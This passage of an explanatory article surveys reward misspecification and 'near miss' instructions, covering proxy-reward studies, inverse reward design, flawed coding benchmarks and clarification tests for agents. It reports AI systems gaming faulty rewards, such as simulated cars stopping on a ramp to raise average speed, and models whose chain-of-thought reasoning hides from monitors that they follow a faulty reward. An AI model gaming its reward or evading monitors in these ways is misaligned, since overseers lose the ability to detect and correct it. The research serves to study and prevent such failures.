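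Training can also make a near miss worse. Suppose the subscription company trains an agent to send win-back offers and rewards it whenever a customer who "cancelled" turns renewal back on. Customers who still have service are probably easier to persuade, so the agent earns more reward by concentrating on them. An agent that simply carried out the manager's request would reach 600 of the people she had in mind, while the trained agent might reach hardly any.

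### Nine faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied how such errors grow with a system's abilities. They used four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, the treatment of diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. For these they wrote nine deliberately faulty proxy rewards of three kinds:

- **Misweighting:** the reward has the right ingredients in the wrong proportions.
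- **Ontological:** the reward uses a different quantity to capture the same concept.
- **Scope:** the reward measures the right thing over too small an area or period.

They then trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy and scored the results with the true reward.

| Simulation | Fault in the proxy | Kind | Did the true reward fall as models grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | Misweighting | No |
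| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Rewards high average speed instead of short commutes | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic | Penalizes harm to health too little | Misweighting | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No |
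| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No |
| Diabetes | Uses health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes, but not suddenly |

Ontological errors most resemble near misses. Three of the four ontological errors lowered the true reward, compared with one of the four misweightings, but nine hand-picked proxies are too few to rank the kinds of error.

Average speed and commute time both seem like reasonable measures of smooth traffic. In the simulation, the model controlled cars joining a highway. Smaller models merged, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. In an invented example, nine cars drive at 60 miles an hour if a tenth stays stopped on the ramp, and all ten drive at 50 if it merges. Average speed is 54 when the tenth car stops and 50 when it merges, so stopping earns a higher proxy reward even though that car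 never finishes its commute. A designer who had tested only the smaller models would have had no reason to question the reward.

The American hospital software used cost in place of need, while the diabetes proxy used health risk in place of cost. Larger models reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. This is a failure only for a patient whose main concern is cost, since lower risk may be the intended target for others.

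Training on a proxy reward can reduce the true reward even when the two are strongly correlated, as they were in most of the cases that Pan and colleagues examined. A designer therefore can't rely on checking the correlation. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad models by comparing each model's actions with those of a smaller model that people had judged acceptable. For the average-speed proxy, three versions of this check ranked a bad model as more suspicious than an acceptable one 53%, 55% and 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

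The networks were tiny by today's standards, so we can't draw conclusions about current systems from the sizes at which they failed. Model size was also only one measure of ability. In Riverraid, larger models did not fail under the reward that undervalued smooth movement, but as a model trained on that reward for longer, the true reward rose and then fell.

### When a step toward the goal becomes the goal

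A step that usually leads to a goal is also a neighbor of the goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyze rewards that mix the two. Their formula is

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V\*.

Here r is the true reward for being in a state, and r̂ is the proxy. V\* is the state's *value*, which measures how good the future is from there if the system acts as well as possible. It is the sum of future rewards after subtracting the best long-run average from each. β is the share of value in the mixture, above 0% and up to 100%. The positive constant c and the constant k only rescale and shift the proxy, so they don't affect which behavior earns the most.

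Their example has three states. In the common state, the system receives no reward, and each attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability ε. Success takes it to the instrumental state, where it receives a reward of −1 per step. From there it can stay or move to the terminal state, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state.

Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1/15. A system that always tries to move on spends an average of 15 steps in the common state for every step in each of the others. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 17 steps, or about 1.12 per step, which is the best possible. Staying in the instrumental state earns −1 per step, the worst possible. The table applies the formula to these numbers, with c = 1 and the value of the common state set to zero.

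| | True reward | Value | Proxy, β = 10% | Proxy, β = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental state | −1 | 16.76 | 0.78 | 1.66 |
| Terminal state | 20 | 18.88 | 19.89 | 19.83 |
| Average per step, always moving on | 1.12 | | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| Average per step, staying in the instrumental state | −1 | | 0.78 | 1.66 |

With 10% mixing, the system still earns more by moving on from the instrumental state. Above about 12.6%, it earns more by staying there forever, so at 15% its true reward drops from the best possible to the worst.

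This small amount of mixing is enough because the instrumental state is one step from the goal, which gives it a high value even though the system receives a penalty there. Mixing in a small share of that value turns the penalty into a modest reward that the system can collect at every step, while it can collect the large reward only about once every 17 steps.

Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed amount of mixing, however small, causes this failure if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof requires ε below β/3 and M above 9/β². For 1% mixing, this means a chance of moving on below 1 in 300 and a goal worth more than 90,000. The failure can occur well before ε and M reach these limits, as in the table, but very slight mixing is mainly a danger when the goal is extremely valuable and hard to reach repeatedly.

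Designers sometimes mix value into the reward on purpose, by rewarding progress to speed up training. Value can also enter when a system learns its reward from people's choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. A common training method assumes that choices reflect only the rewards in the options shown, so it can end up rewarding eating vegetables as an end rather than as a means to health. With unlimited data on single-step choices made for their long-term value, the reward it learns is the value function itself.

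In an earlier experiment by other researchers, an agent with a learned reward played the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. To finish the level, it had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. This behavior fits the pattern, although Marklund and colleagues caution that real learned rewards are unlikely to match their formula exactly.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

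One remedy is to stop treating the written reward as a definition of the goal. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat it as evidence of what the designer wanted in the setting where they tested it. The method has four steps:

1. List possible true rewards, with a prior probability for each.
2. Work out how a system that follows the written reward would behave in the training setting.
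3. Score that behavior under each possible true reward, and raise the probability of those that rate it highly.
4. In a new setting, choose a plan that does as well as possible under the worst of the plausible rewards.

The third step uses Bayes' rule:

P(intended | written) ∝ P(written | intended) × P(intended),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The chance that a designer with a particular intention would write this reward is proportional to exp(b × score). The score is the true reward that the resulting behavior would earn in the training setting, and b reflects how good the designer is at choosing rewards.

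In the main example of "Inverse Reward Design", a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The training map has no lava, so she doesn't mention it. A reward that penalizes lava and one that ignores it would produce the same behavior on that map, so either could be what she wants. When the robot later encounters lava, it goes around it in case she would object.

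The method worked reliably in simulations where the robot could recognize each type of terrain. In a harder version, the robot had only raw sensor readings and the designer had forgotten that lava might exist. A robot using the method still entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. Both robots did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that could label terrain only as dirt, grass or target.

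This approach suits the October request well. Mailings sent before the company introduced annual plans would have reached the same people under either reading, so their success supports both readings equally. If wrongly emailing a customer were worse than missing one, a cautious agent would email only the 600 people who belong to both groups.

But inverse reward design assumes that the written reward worked well where the designer tested it. In the hospital software, cost was the wrong target for choosing patients from the start, so the method would have treated the designers' choice of cost as evidence that they wanted to predict cost. The list of possible rewards must also include something close to the true one. And a cautious robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, such as the giant pot of gold that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention. They expect that follow-up questions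 to the designer will be essential.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) adds those questions. In its example, Alice adjusts a flight-booking agent until it picks a $7 nonstop daytime flight. She would pay $3 to avoid flying overnight, but she forgot to include this in the reward because the agent never picked an overnight flight in training. With the new method, she chooses between two rewards, one that would select a $6 overnight flight and one that would select an $8 daytime flight. Her choice of the second reveals the missing preference, much as a question about Ana would reveal whom the manager means.

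In simulations, small sets of options gave better results than plain inverse reward design after as few as five questions. But the people answering were also simulated, and the method cannot learn about anything absent from the training setting. If every flight in training were in the daytime, Alice's choices between them could not show that she dislikes flying overnight.

### Modeling what the author expected

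Sometimes the designer is wrong about how the world works. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) imagine a supervisor who wants a robot to reach a safe state by pressing one of two switches. If she mixes up the switches, she will write a reward that sends the robot to the unsafe state, and a reward that made it press the correct switch would look wrong to her. They argue that since no reward would work both in her mind and in reality, the robot should look for the outcome she expected rather than for a single true reward.

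Their method starts from the user's beliefs about the world and works forward:

1. Find every plan that would be best under the written reward if those beliefs were true.
2. Treat any state that all of these plans reach as a possible goal, and any state that none of them reaches as possibly forbidden.
3. Look for a plan that would work in the real world, reaching all the possible goals and avoiding everything possibly forbidden.
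4. If there isn't one, ask about a state that causes a conflict: "do I need to visit" it, or "do I need to avoid" it?
5. Update the lists and try again until a plan works, no plan is possible, or no questions remain.

The lists in the second step are deliberately too long. Most states that look forbidden are ones the user's plan didn't need to include, so the method queries them only when they are obstacles.

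Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on five kinds of small grid world in which the user had some mistaken beliefs, such as where an obstacle was. The method needed an average of 1.4 to 14.3 questions, depending on the type and size of grid, and took less than five minutes. By design, its plans never violated what the user expected. A version of inverse reward design violated an average of about one to six expectations, but the comparison was unfair because the researchers had replaced that version's inference step with a shortcut and it had no way to query the user.

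The guarantee holds only if the agent knows the user's beliefs, the user expects the best plan under those beliefs, and the user answers questions correctly. The researchers supplied the beliefs and simulated the answers. For the October request, the agent would need to know that the manager thinks cancelling ends a customer's service. If it knew that, it would already have found the near miss. The method could still help if the agent had several guesses about her beliefs, because it could ask whether the mailing needs to avoid customers who still have service.

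*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gives less weight to a reward when people disagree about it or when several copies of the system estimate its consequences differently, rather than trying to infer the intended reward. This reduced reward gaming by up to 93.6% in tests. The method assumes that errors in the reward are larger where uncertainty is greater. A near miss can break that assumption. Everyone at the subscription company would agree on who had "cancelled", so the system would give the reward full weight.

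### What a monitor sees

A system's own reasoning might reveal that its reward is wrong. Many language models write out a *chain of thought* before answering, and developers use other models to monitor it for misbehavior. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested whether this monitoring works when the reward differs from the instruction. They trained three models on three tasks, once with a correct reward and once with a faulty one. The last column gives the share of answers that followed the faulty reward after training on it.

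| Instruction | What the faulty reward favored | Answers that followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% |
| Score two responses that people liked equally | Preferring Google's Gemini to Anthropic's Claude | 93–100% |
| Write code that solves a problem | Passing some of the tests but failing others | 59–67% |

When the models followed the faulty reward, the monitor flagged only 18% of their answers on average. On the first task, models would reason about staying within the limit and then write up to three times as much. Training had changed what they produced, but their reasoning was still mostly about the instruction. Such reasoning gives a monitor little evidence that the reward named a different target from the intended one.

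These rewards openly contradicted the instructions, so they were not near misses. Yan and Hewitt repeated the first task without mentioning the word limit, which removed the contradiction. On a scale where 1 is perfect monitoring, the average score barely changed, from 0.21 to 0.19. It fell for two models and rose for the third, whose reasoning listed so many topics that the monitor could predict a long answer. A reward can therefore be hard to detect from a model's reasoning even when the instruction doesn't conflict with it.

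Yan and Hewitt propose a remedy that does not require knowing the fault in advance. They collect answers and their scores from a first round of training and have another model describe what the reward seems to favor. They then train the original model again with this description in half of the prompts. Afterward, the monitor flagged 85% of the relevant answers. The models still followed the faulty reward 79% of the time, compared with 87% before, so the method mostly helps detect the problem. It also caused more false alarms about some correctly trained models.

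The descriptions might be even more useful to the person who wrote the reward. In one description, the reward favored the response written by Gemini "regardless of response quality". A designer who had meant to reward good judgment would see the mistake before starting the second round. Near misses would probably be harder to spot this way, because a description such as "favors customers who cancelled" could repeat the designer's own wrong term. Yan and Hewitt did not test whether designers catch errors by reading the descriptions.

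### Tests that check a neighbor

Test suites can have the same fault when the request is correct but the test checks for something close to it. SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming problems, shows how hard this is to prevent. Each problem comes from a real report about open-source software. An AI system sees the report and the code, writes a fix, and succeeds only if the fix passes tests it cannot see. The developers who originally fixed the problem wrote those tests to check their own solution.

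OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes a first attempt, in 2024, to remove faulty problems. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three developers on each, and kept 500.

Many faults remained after the first audit. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems.

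| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Narrow tests require one particular way of solving the problem | 35.5% |
| Wide tests also check for features that the description does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one problem, the task is to make a diagram tool read the type labels in Python code. The tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. These tests check a narrower neighbor of the request. In another problem, the original developers had fixed three faults in a mathematical function at once. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three, so they check a broader neighbor of the request.

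The 59.4% error rate applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which a model often failed, and not to the whole benchmark. That is about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems have errors.

A model can also pass a faulty test for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description did not ask for, and the model recalled the setting in its reasoning from the software's release notes. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended the newer, harder SWE-Bench Pro.

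OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers identified 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, on which the best models' success rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model can score at most 70% from sound tasks alone, so some of those successes must come from broken tasks.

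Besides narrow and wide tests, the reviewers found tests that let incomplete fixes pass and descriptions that pointed to the wrong behavior. The misleading descriptions most resemble a near miss in an instruction. Incomplete tests are probably more dangerous in training than strict ones, because they reward unfinished work, whereas a strict test withholds a reward the system has earned.

The engineers in these audits could compare each test with the description and the original fix. A test for the October mailing might have no such independent source to compare it with. If its author started from the manager's sentence, the test would fail an agent that correctly sent 900 emails. It would be safer to write the test from the purpose of the offer, with "cancelled" blanked out.

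## Testing whether an AI system catches near misses

To find out whether an agent would catch the manager's mistake, a developer needs a test that contains known mistakes. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published several tests of when agents ask questions, but most take a complete request and remove part of it or make part of it vague. They measure how agents handle missing information rather than near misses, though their methods would carry over.

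### HiL-Bench

*HIL-BENCH* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 tasks, half software repairs and half database queries. Trained annotators put three to five obstacles in each task, for a total of 1,131.

| Obstacle | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 42% | Count the "quick pit stops", with no time limit for "quick" |
| Ambiguous request | 36% | Select "countries in the Middle East", which people define differently |
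| Contradictory information | 22% | Report on northern California schools, but the schools named are in the south |

The agent can't find the answers in the code or the database, so it has to ask. A language model with a list of the obstacles plays the human. If the agent's question targets an obstacle on the list, the model supplies the answer, and otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". Without this help, the models used to check the tasks solved at most 5% of them.

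Many obstacles become apparent only during the work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the obstacles when it could explore the database, but only 11% from the task description alone.

The main score, Ask-F1, combines *precision*, the share of the agent's questions that are relevant, with *recall*, the share of obstacles that its questions resolve:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

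Suppose a task has five obstacles and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An ordinary average of the two would be 44%, which would make asking about everything look like a reasonable strategy.

The four models in the main experiment came out in early 2026. A task counts as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

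| Tasks and model | Solved with all the answers | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
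| Software: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Software: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Every model did far worse when it had to ask questions. The GPT models asked too few. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged one question per database task, although each task had about four obstacles. Gemini 3.1 Pro found many more obstacles in the database tasks, but nearly two-thirds of its questions there were irrelevant.

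The success rates make the models look worse at asking than they are, because an agent must resolve every obstacle to solve a task. An agent with an 80% chance of resolving each of four obstacles would resolve all four only 41% of the time, if the chances were independent.

Newer models did better. GPT-5.5, from spring 2026, solved 32% of the software tasks, compared with 1% for GPT-5.4. Its Ask-F1 across both kinds of task was 53%. Claude Opus 4.7, also from that spring, improved less. It solved somewhat more tasks than Opus 4.6, but its Ask-F1 was slightly lower.

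Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, an open model from 2025, to ask better questions. The model gained 0.3 points for a question that targeted an obstacle and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it also gained points equal to the share of obstacles it had found. In a task with four obstacles, finding a new one therefore added 0.55 points in total, so asking a question raised the expected score if the question had more than about a 15% chance of finding one.

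After training on 120 tasks, the model asked better questions and solved more of the 30 tasks held back for testing. Training on database tasks also improved its questions about software, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned something general about when to ask. But 30 tasks is a small test, and every training task contained obstacles, so the model couldn't learn from them when a request needs no questions.

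### Complete and incomplete requests

To measure false alarms, a test has to include requests with nothing wrong. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did this with the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o shortened each problem report, keeping its technical terms but removing much of the detail, especially code and error messages. Six models from 2024 and 2025 then worked on the reports.

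When the models had to question a simulated user who had the full report, every model solved significantly more problems than it did without asking questions, up to 74% more. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with complete reports, while DeepSeek-V2 reached 59% of its own and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

In another experiment, each model received either a complete or a shortened report and decided whether to ask questions. The mildest instructions said it could ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest said that asking was critical to success.

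| Model | Asked about complete reports: mild / strong | Failed to ask about shortened reports: mild / strong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% / 3% | 44% / 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% / 36% | 81% / 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% / 6% | 97% / 66% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30% / 4% | 31% / 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% / 93% | 57% / 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures with the stronger instructions. Llama started asking about nearly everything, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked. A developer who looked only at the shortened reports would have concluded that the stronger instructions had almost fixed Llama's failure to ask.

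These models are old, but the comparison still helps in judging how hard a near miss would be to catch. Most of the models couldn't tell a shortened report from a complete one, even though the shortened report was visibly less detailed. A near miss may lack that clue, since "cancelled in October" and "service ended in October" are equally detailed.

In a similar test, Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, had one agent look for missing information while another wrote the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, this arrangement solved 69.4% of the problems, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask questions. A blog post on the study, *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), reports 54.8% for an agent that couldn't ask and 70.4% for one with complete reports. According to the post, Kimi K2.6, an open model from 2026, also reached 69.4%, but on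 tasks where it asked questions, it averaged nearly nine, compared with about three for Sonnet.

The post's figures also show that Sonnet chose well when to ask. It asked nothing on 31.2% of the tasks and solved 77% of those, almost the same share as the agent that couldn't ask. It solved 66% of the remaining tasks, while the other agent solved about 44% of them, judging from its overall results.

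*CONTRA* (2026) likewise splits the work into two steps, first listing a broad range of possible questions and then filtering out the unnecessary ones. On another coding benchmark, this method balanced precision and recall better than three others with all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5. An agent could handle near misses in the same order, by listing many neighbors and then asking about only a few of them.

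Two other benchmarks make requests vaguer, not just shorter. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) includes vague terms, such as "organize" in place of "sort". GPT-5 Coder asked whether "organize" meant sorting and in which order. CodeLlama, a much older model, also guessed that it meant sorting, but failed because it chose the order without asking. So this example tests whether a model notices a missing detail at least as much as whether it understands the wrong word. According to the same blog post, vague terms hurt performance slightly more than missing goals or missing premises across models from 2025 and earlier.

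Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ICAE-Bench*, made the requirements for 480 complete software projects vague, to three different degrees. Asking a simulated user questions helped the six models they tested, but the models still did worse than with full requirements. Learning more of the requirements did not always improve the results, because the agents often failed to use the answers in the finished software.

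### Requests that state something false

In all these tests, a careful agent can find a gap by comparing the request with what the task needs, but a near miss leaves no such gap. The HiL-Bench request about California schools mentions both north and south, so an agent can see that something is wrong. If the author had meant the north but mentioned only the south, the request would be a near miss and would look sound.

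Some recent benchmarks contain false statements, but an agent can usually disprove them with general knowledge or careful reasoning. *When and What to Ask* (2026) adds confidently stated errors, such as a wrong step in algebra, to questions but leaves their original facts intact. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) puts factual errors in routine requests, such as one to discuss the controversy when OpenAI released GPT-4 "in 2019".

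*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) comes closer to ordinary office work. In one task, a user asks an agent to delete a folder and says it is empty, but it may contain a file. The paper recommends that the agent check such a claim itself if it can do so without changing anything, and otherwise ask the user. This is also good advice for the October request, as long as the agent checks something like the campaign plan and not just the customer database.

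Some of the altered requests in *Drift-Bench* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) may be near misses. A language model altered working tasks in four ways, including changing the user's goal and modifying particular values. A changed goal or value could be a neighbor of the original, but the researchers did not control how close it was. They also describe these faults as unclear goals and as missing or cluttered details, so the results mix several problems.

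They tested seven models, mostly from 2025. In tasks that involved a high-risk tool, the agents used it without first getting useful clarification about 71% of the time when the request contained a false premise or a faulty value, and just over 40% of the time when the goal was faulty. On tasks where the agents could inspect the system they were working on, being able to ask raised their success rate by an average of 20 percentage points when a value was faulty, but only about 9 when the goal was. On tasks that used outside services, asking made the results worse, partly because the agents began to make formatting errors or gave up too soon.

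### Mistaken users in TiGanEval

TiGanEval is the closest of these tests to a near miss because its simulated users are sincerely mistaken. In one example from *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an online checkout keeps timing out, so a user asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so an agent that follows the instruction will charge customers twice.

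The benchmark has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks. Each task has five requirements that an agent can work out from the project's code, records or behavior. The user knows only some of them and may be wrong about the cause of a problem. These are the results for five of the models, all from 2026. Success means the agent's first submission met all five requirements.

| Model | Complete instruction | User's instruction |
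|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1% | 10.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 75.0% | 21.9% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.3% | 25.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.1% | 10.9% |

Eight leading models met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements on their first attempt when told to treat the instruction as evidence than when told to follow it literally. Making a plan before starting did not raise the success rate of any of the three models tested this way.

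Liu and colleagues examined 100 failures. In 10 of them, the agent acted on the user's mistaken belief even though the records contradicted it. In another 21, the agent ran a check that showed the problem but didn't fix it. An agent handling the October request could fail the same way by reading that 600 recipients still have service and sending the emails anyway.

TiGanEval still isn't a test of near misses. The user's instruction covers at most two of the five requirements, so most of what the agent has to find is missing rather than wrong. The results can't distinguish an agent that overlooks wrong targets from one that overlooks omissions. They also measure success, not how often an agent would question a sound instruction.

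### How often agents ask

An agent can catch a near miss by asking a question, but models differ in how often they ask. Gulati and colleagues tested three models on 100 office tasks that were missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests newer models as agents that operate a computer for simulated users who leave some of their requirements unsaid. When the task was to find information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model did so in more than 5%. Across all kinds of tasks, the models asked a total of 609 questions. Of these, 24% were about something the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already said, and the rest were unrelated to what the user needed.

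When the task involved taking an action, how often agents asked questions depended heavily on the user's instructions. They asked in 78% of runs if the user had requested a chance to review first, and in 16% if the user had told them to go ahead. Most of the questions in the first group only sought confirmation, and questions of that kind are the least likely to expose a near miss.

Asking the user for clarification sometimes made things worse. In one task, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, so the answers gave the agent a clear but wrong target and every run failed. The agent succeeded at the same task when it didn't ask.

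These rates come from tests in which researchers chose the tasks and wrote the users' instructions, so agents in real use may ask more or less often. Real conversations do give agents plenty to ask about. Liu and colleagues analyzed 100 exchanges between developers and coding agents and found that 56% of the opening instructions left out something that later proved necessary. Users later added useful requirements, 52% of which the agent could have inferred from the project. Liu and colleagues did not count how many instructions contained a wrong term.

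### A test with matched pairs

A direct test of near misses needs requests that look alike but differ in what their writers meant. *RPCBench* (2026), which tests recommendation systems, is a useful starting point because it has a language model write one correct and one corrupted request for each case. Orchid similarly pairs clear and ambiguous descriptions.

One pair isn't enough, though. If "cancelled" were always the wrong word, an agent could pass by objecting whenever it saw it. Each word therefore has to be right for some authors and wrong for others:

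| Request | Author means service ended | Author means switched off renewal |
|---|---|---|
| "Everyone whose service ended in October" | Correct | Near miss |
| "Everyone who cancelled in October" | Near miss | Correct |

An agent that reacts only to the wording will question correct requests as often as near misses. To tell them apart, it has to use clues about the author's purpose, so the researchers should vary those clues too.

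| Where the clue is | Example | What a good agent does |
|---|---|---|
| In the request | The email is a "win-back offer" | Checks the records or asks the author |
| In a file it must look for | The campaign plan refers to people whose service ended | Reads the plan and tells the author about the conflict |
| Nowhere except in the author's mind | The request gives no purpose and there is no plan | Asks if a mistake would cost enough |

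The last row also checks the test itself. Without a clue, the agent sees the same material whether the request is right or wrong, so it should question both at the same rate, apart from chance. If it questions the near misses more often than the correct requests, by more than chance would explain, the researchers have accidentally left a clue in.

The neighbors should also vary in their distance from the intended concept. Distance can be measured by closeness in meaning, which people could grade with the four questions from the WorkRB challenge, or by how much the results overlap. In the October example, 1,500 people are in at least one group and 600 are in both, an overlap of 40%. The two measures can give different results, because two terms with close meanings may pick out very different customers. A few distant substitutes, such as "everyone who renewed", would show whether agents miss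 close substitutes but catch distant ones, as people overlook Moses but would notice a less similar name.

The simulated author has to treat the wrong word as correct, so it should confirm that word when asked about it and give the right answer only to a question that reveals the difference, such as the one about Ana. In HiL-Bench, by contrast, any relevant question gets the correct answer. The researchers should also try the same questions on people, because a simulated author may be more consistent than a real one or notice its own mistake too easily.

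Scoring also needs more than two categories:

| What the agent does | If the request is a near miss | If the request is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Carries it out as written | Missed error | Correct |
| Asks a question that reveals the difference | Caught | False alarm |
| Asks only for confirmation | Missed error and an interruption | False alarm |
| Switches to the neighbor without saying so | Right result, but the author learns nothing | New error |
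| Looks for evidence, then asks or acts on what it finds | Depends on the final choice | Depends on the final choice |

Ask-F1 would be a poor main score for this test because its precision changes with the mix of tasks. It is better to report separately the share of near misses the system fails to catch and the share of correct requests it questions. The test also needs a strict definition of an "unnecessary" question. The wrong-record study excused any question about a task with confusing alternatives. Every request in this test has a plausible neighbor, so that rule would excuse every false alarm.

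### When most requests are correct

A detector can do well on such a test and still raise mostly false alarms in real use, where near misses are probably rare. As a made-up example, suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are near misses. A detector that catches 80% of them raises 16 correct alarms. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the other 980 requests, it raises 98 false alarms. Only 16 of its 114 alarms, or 14%, are correct.

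| Situation | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 near misses in 1,000 requests | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| The same, but the detector catches all 20 | 20 | 98 | 17% |
| The same, but it wrongly flags only 1% | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| A test with 500 near misses and 500 correct requests | 400 | 50 | 89% |

The top and bottom rows show the same detector. A developer who saw only the 89% would badly overestimate how useful its warnings would be. In the table, reducing false alarms improves the warnings much more than catching the last few errors does.

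The agent's questions can be worth their cost even if most are false alarms. At $20 a question, 114 questions cost $2,280, or about $143 for each near miss caught. That is worth paying if each mistake would cost $6,000, as in the October mailing, but not if it would cost $25. If the false alarms made people careless, and they noticed only one in five of the mistakes the agent raised, the cost per near miss caught would rise to about $710.

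The test therefore needs many correct requests. If a detector wrongly flags 5 out of 50, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 21%, or about 40 to 210 false alarms in the 1,000 requests. If it wrongly flags 100 out of 1,000, the range narrows to 8–12%.

An agent could also check its suspicions before it interrupts anyone. If it read old campaign plans and dismissed 88 of the 98 false alarms, but also one of the 16 correct suspicions, the manager and her colleagues would get 25 questions instead of 114, and 15 of them would concern a real mistake.
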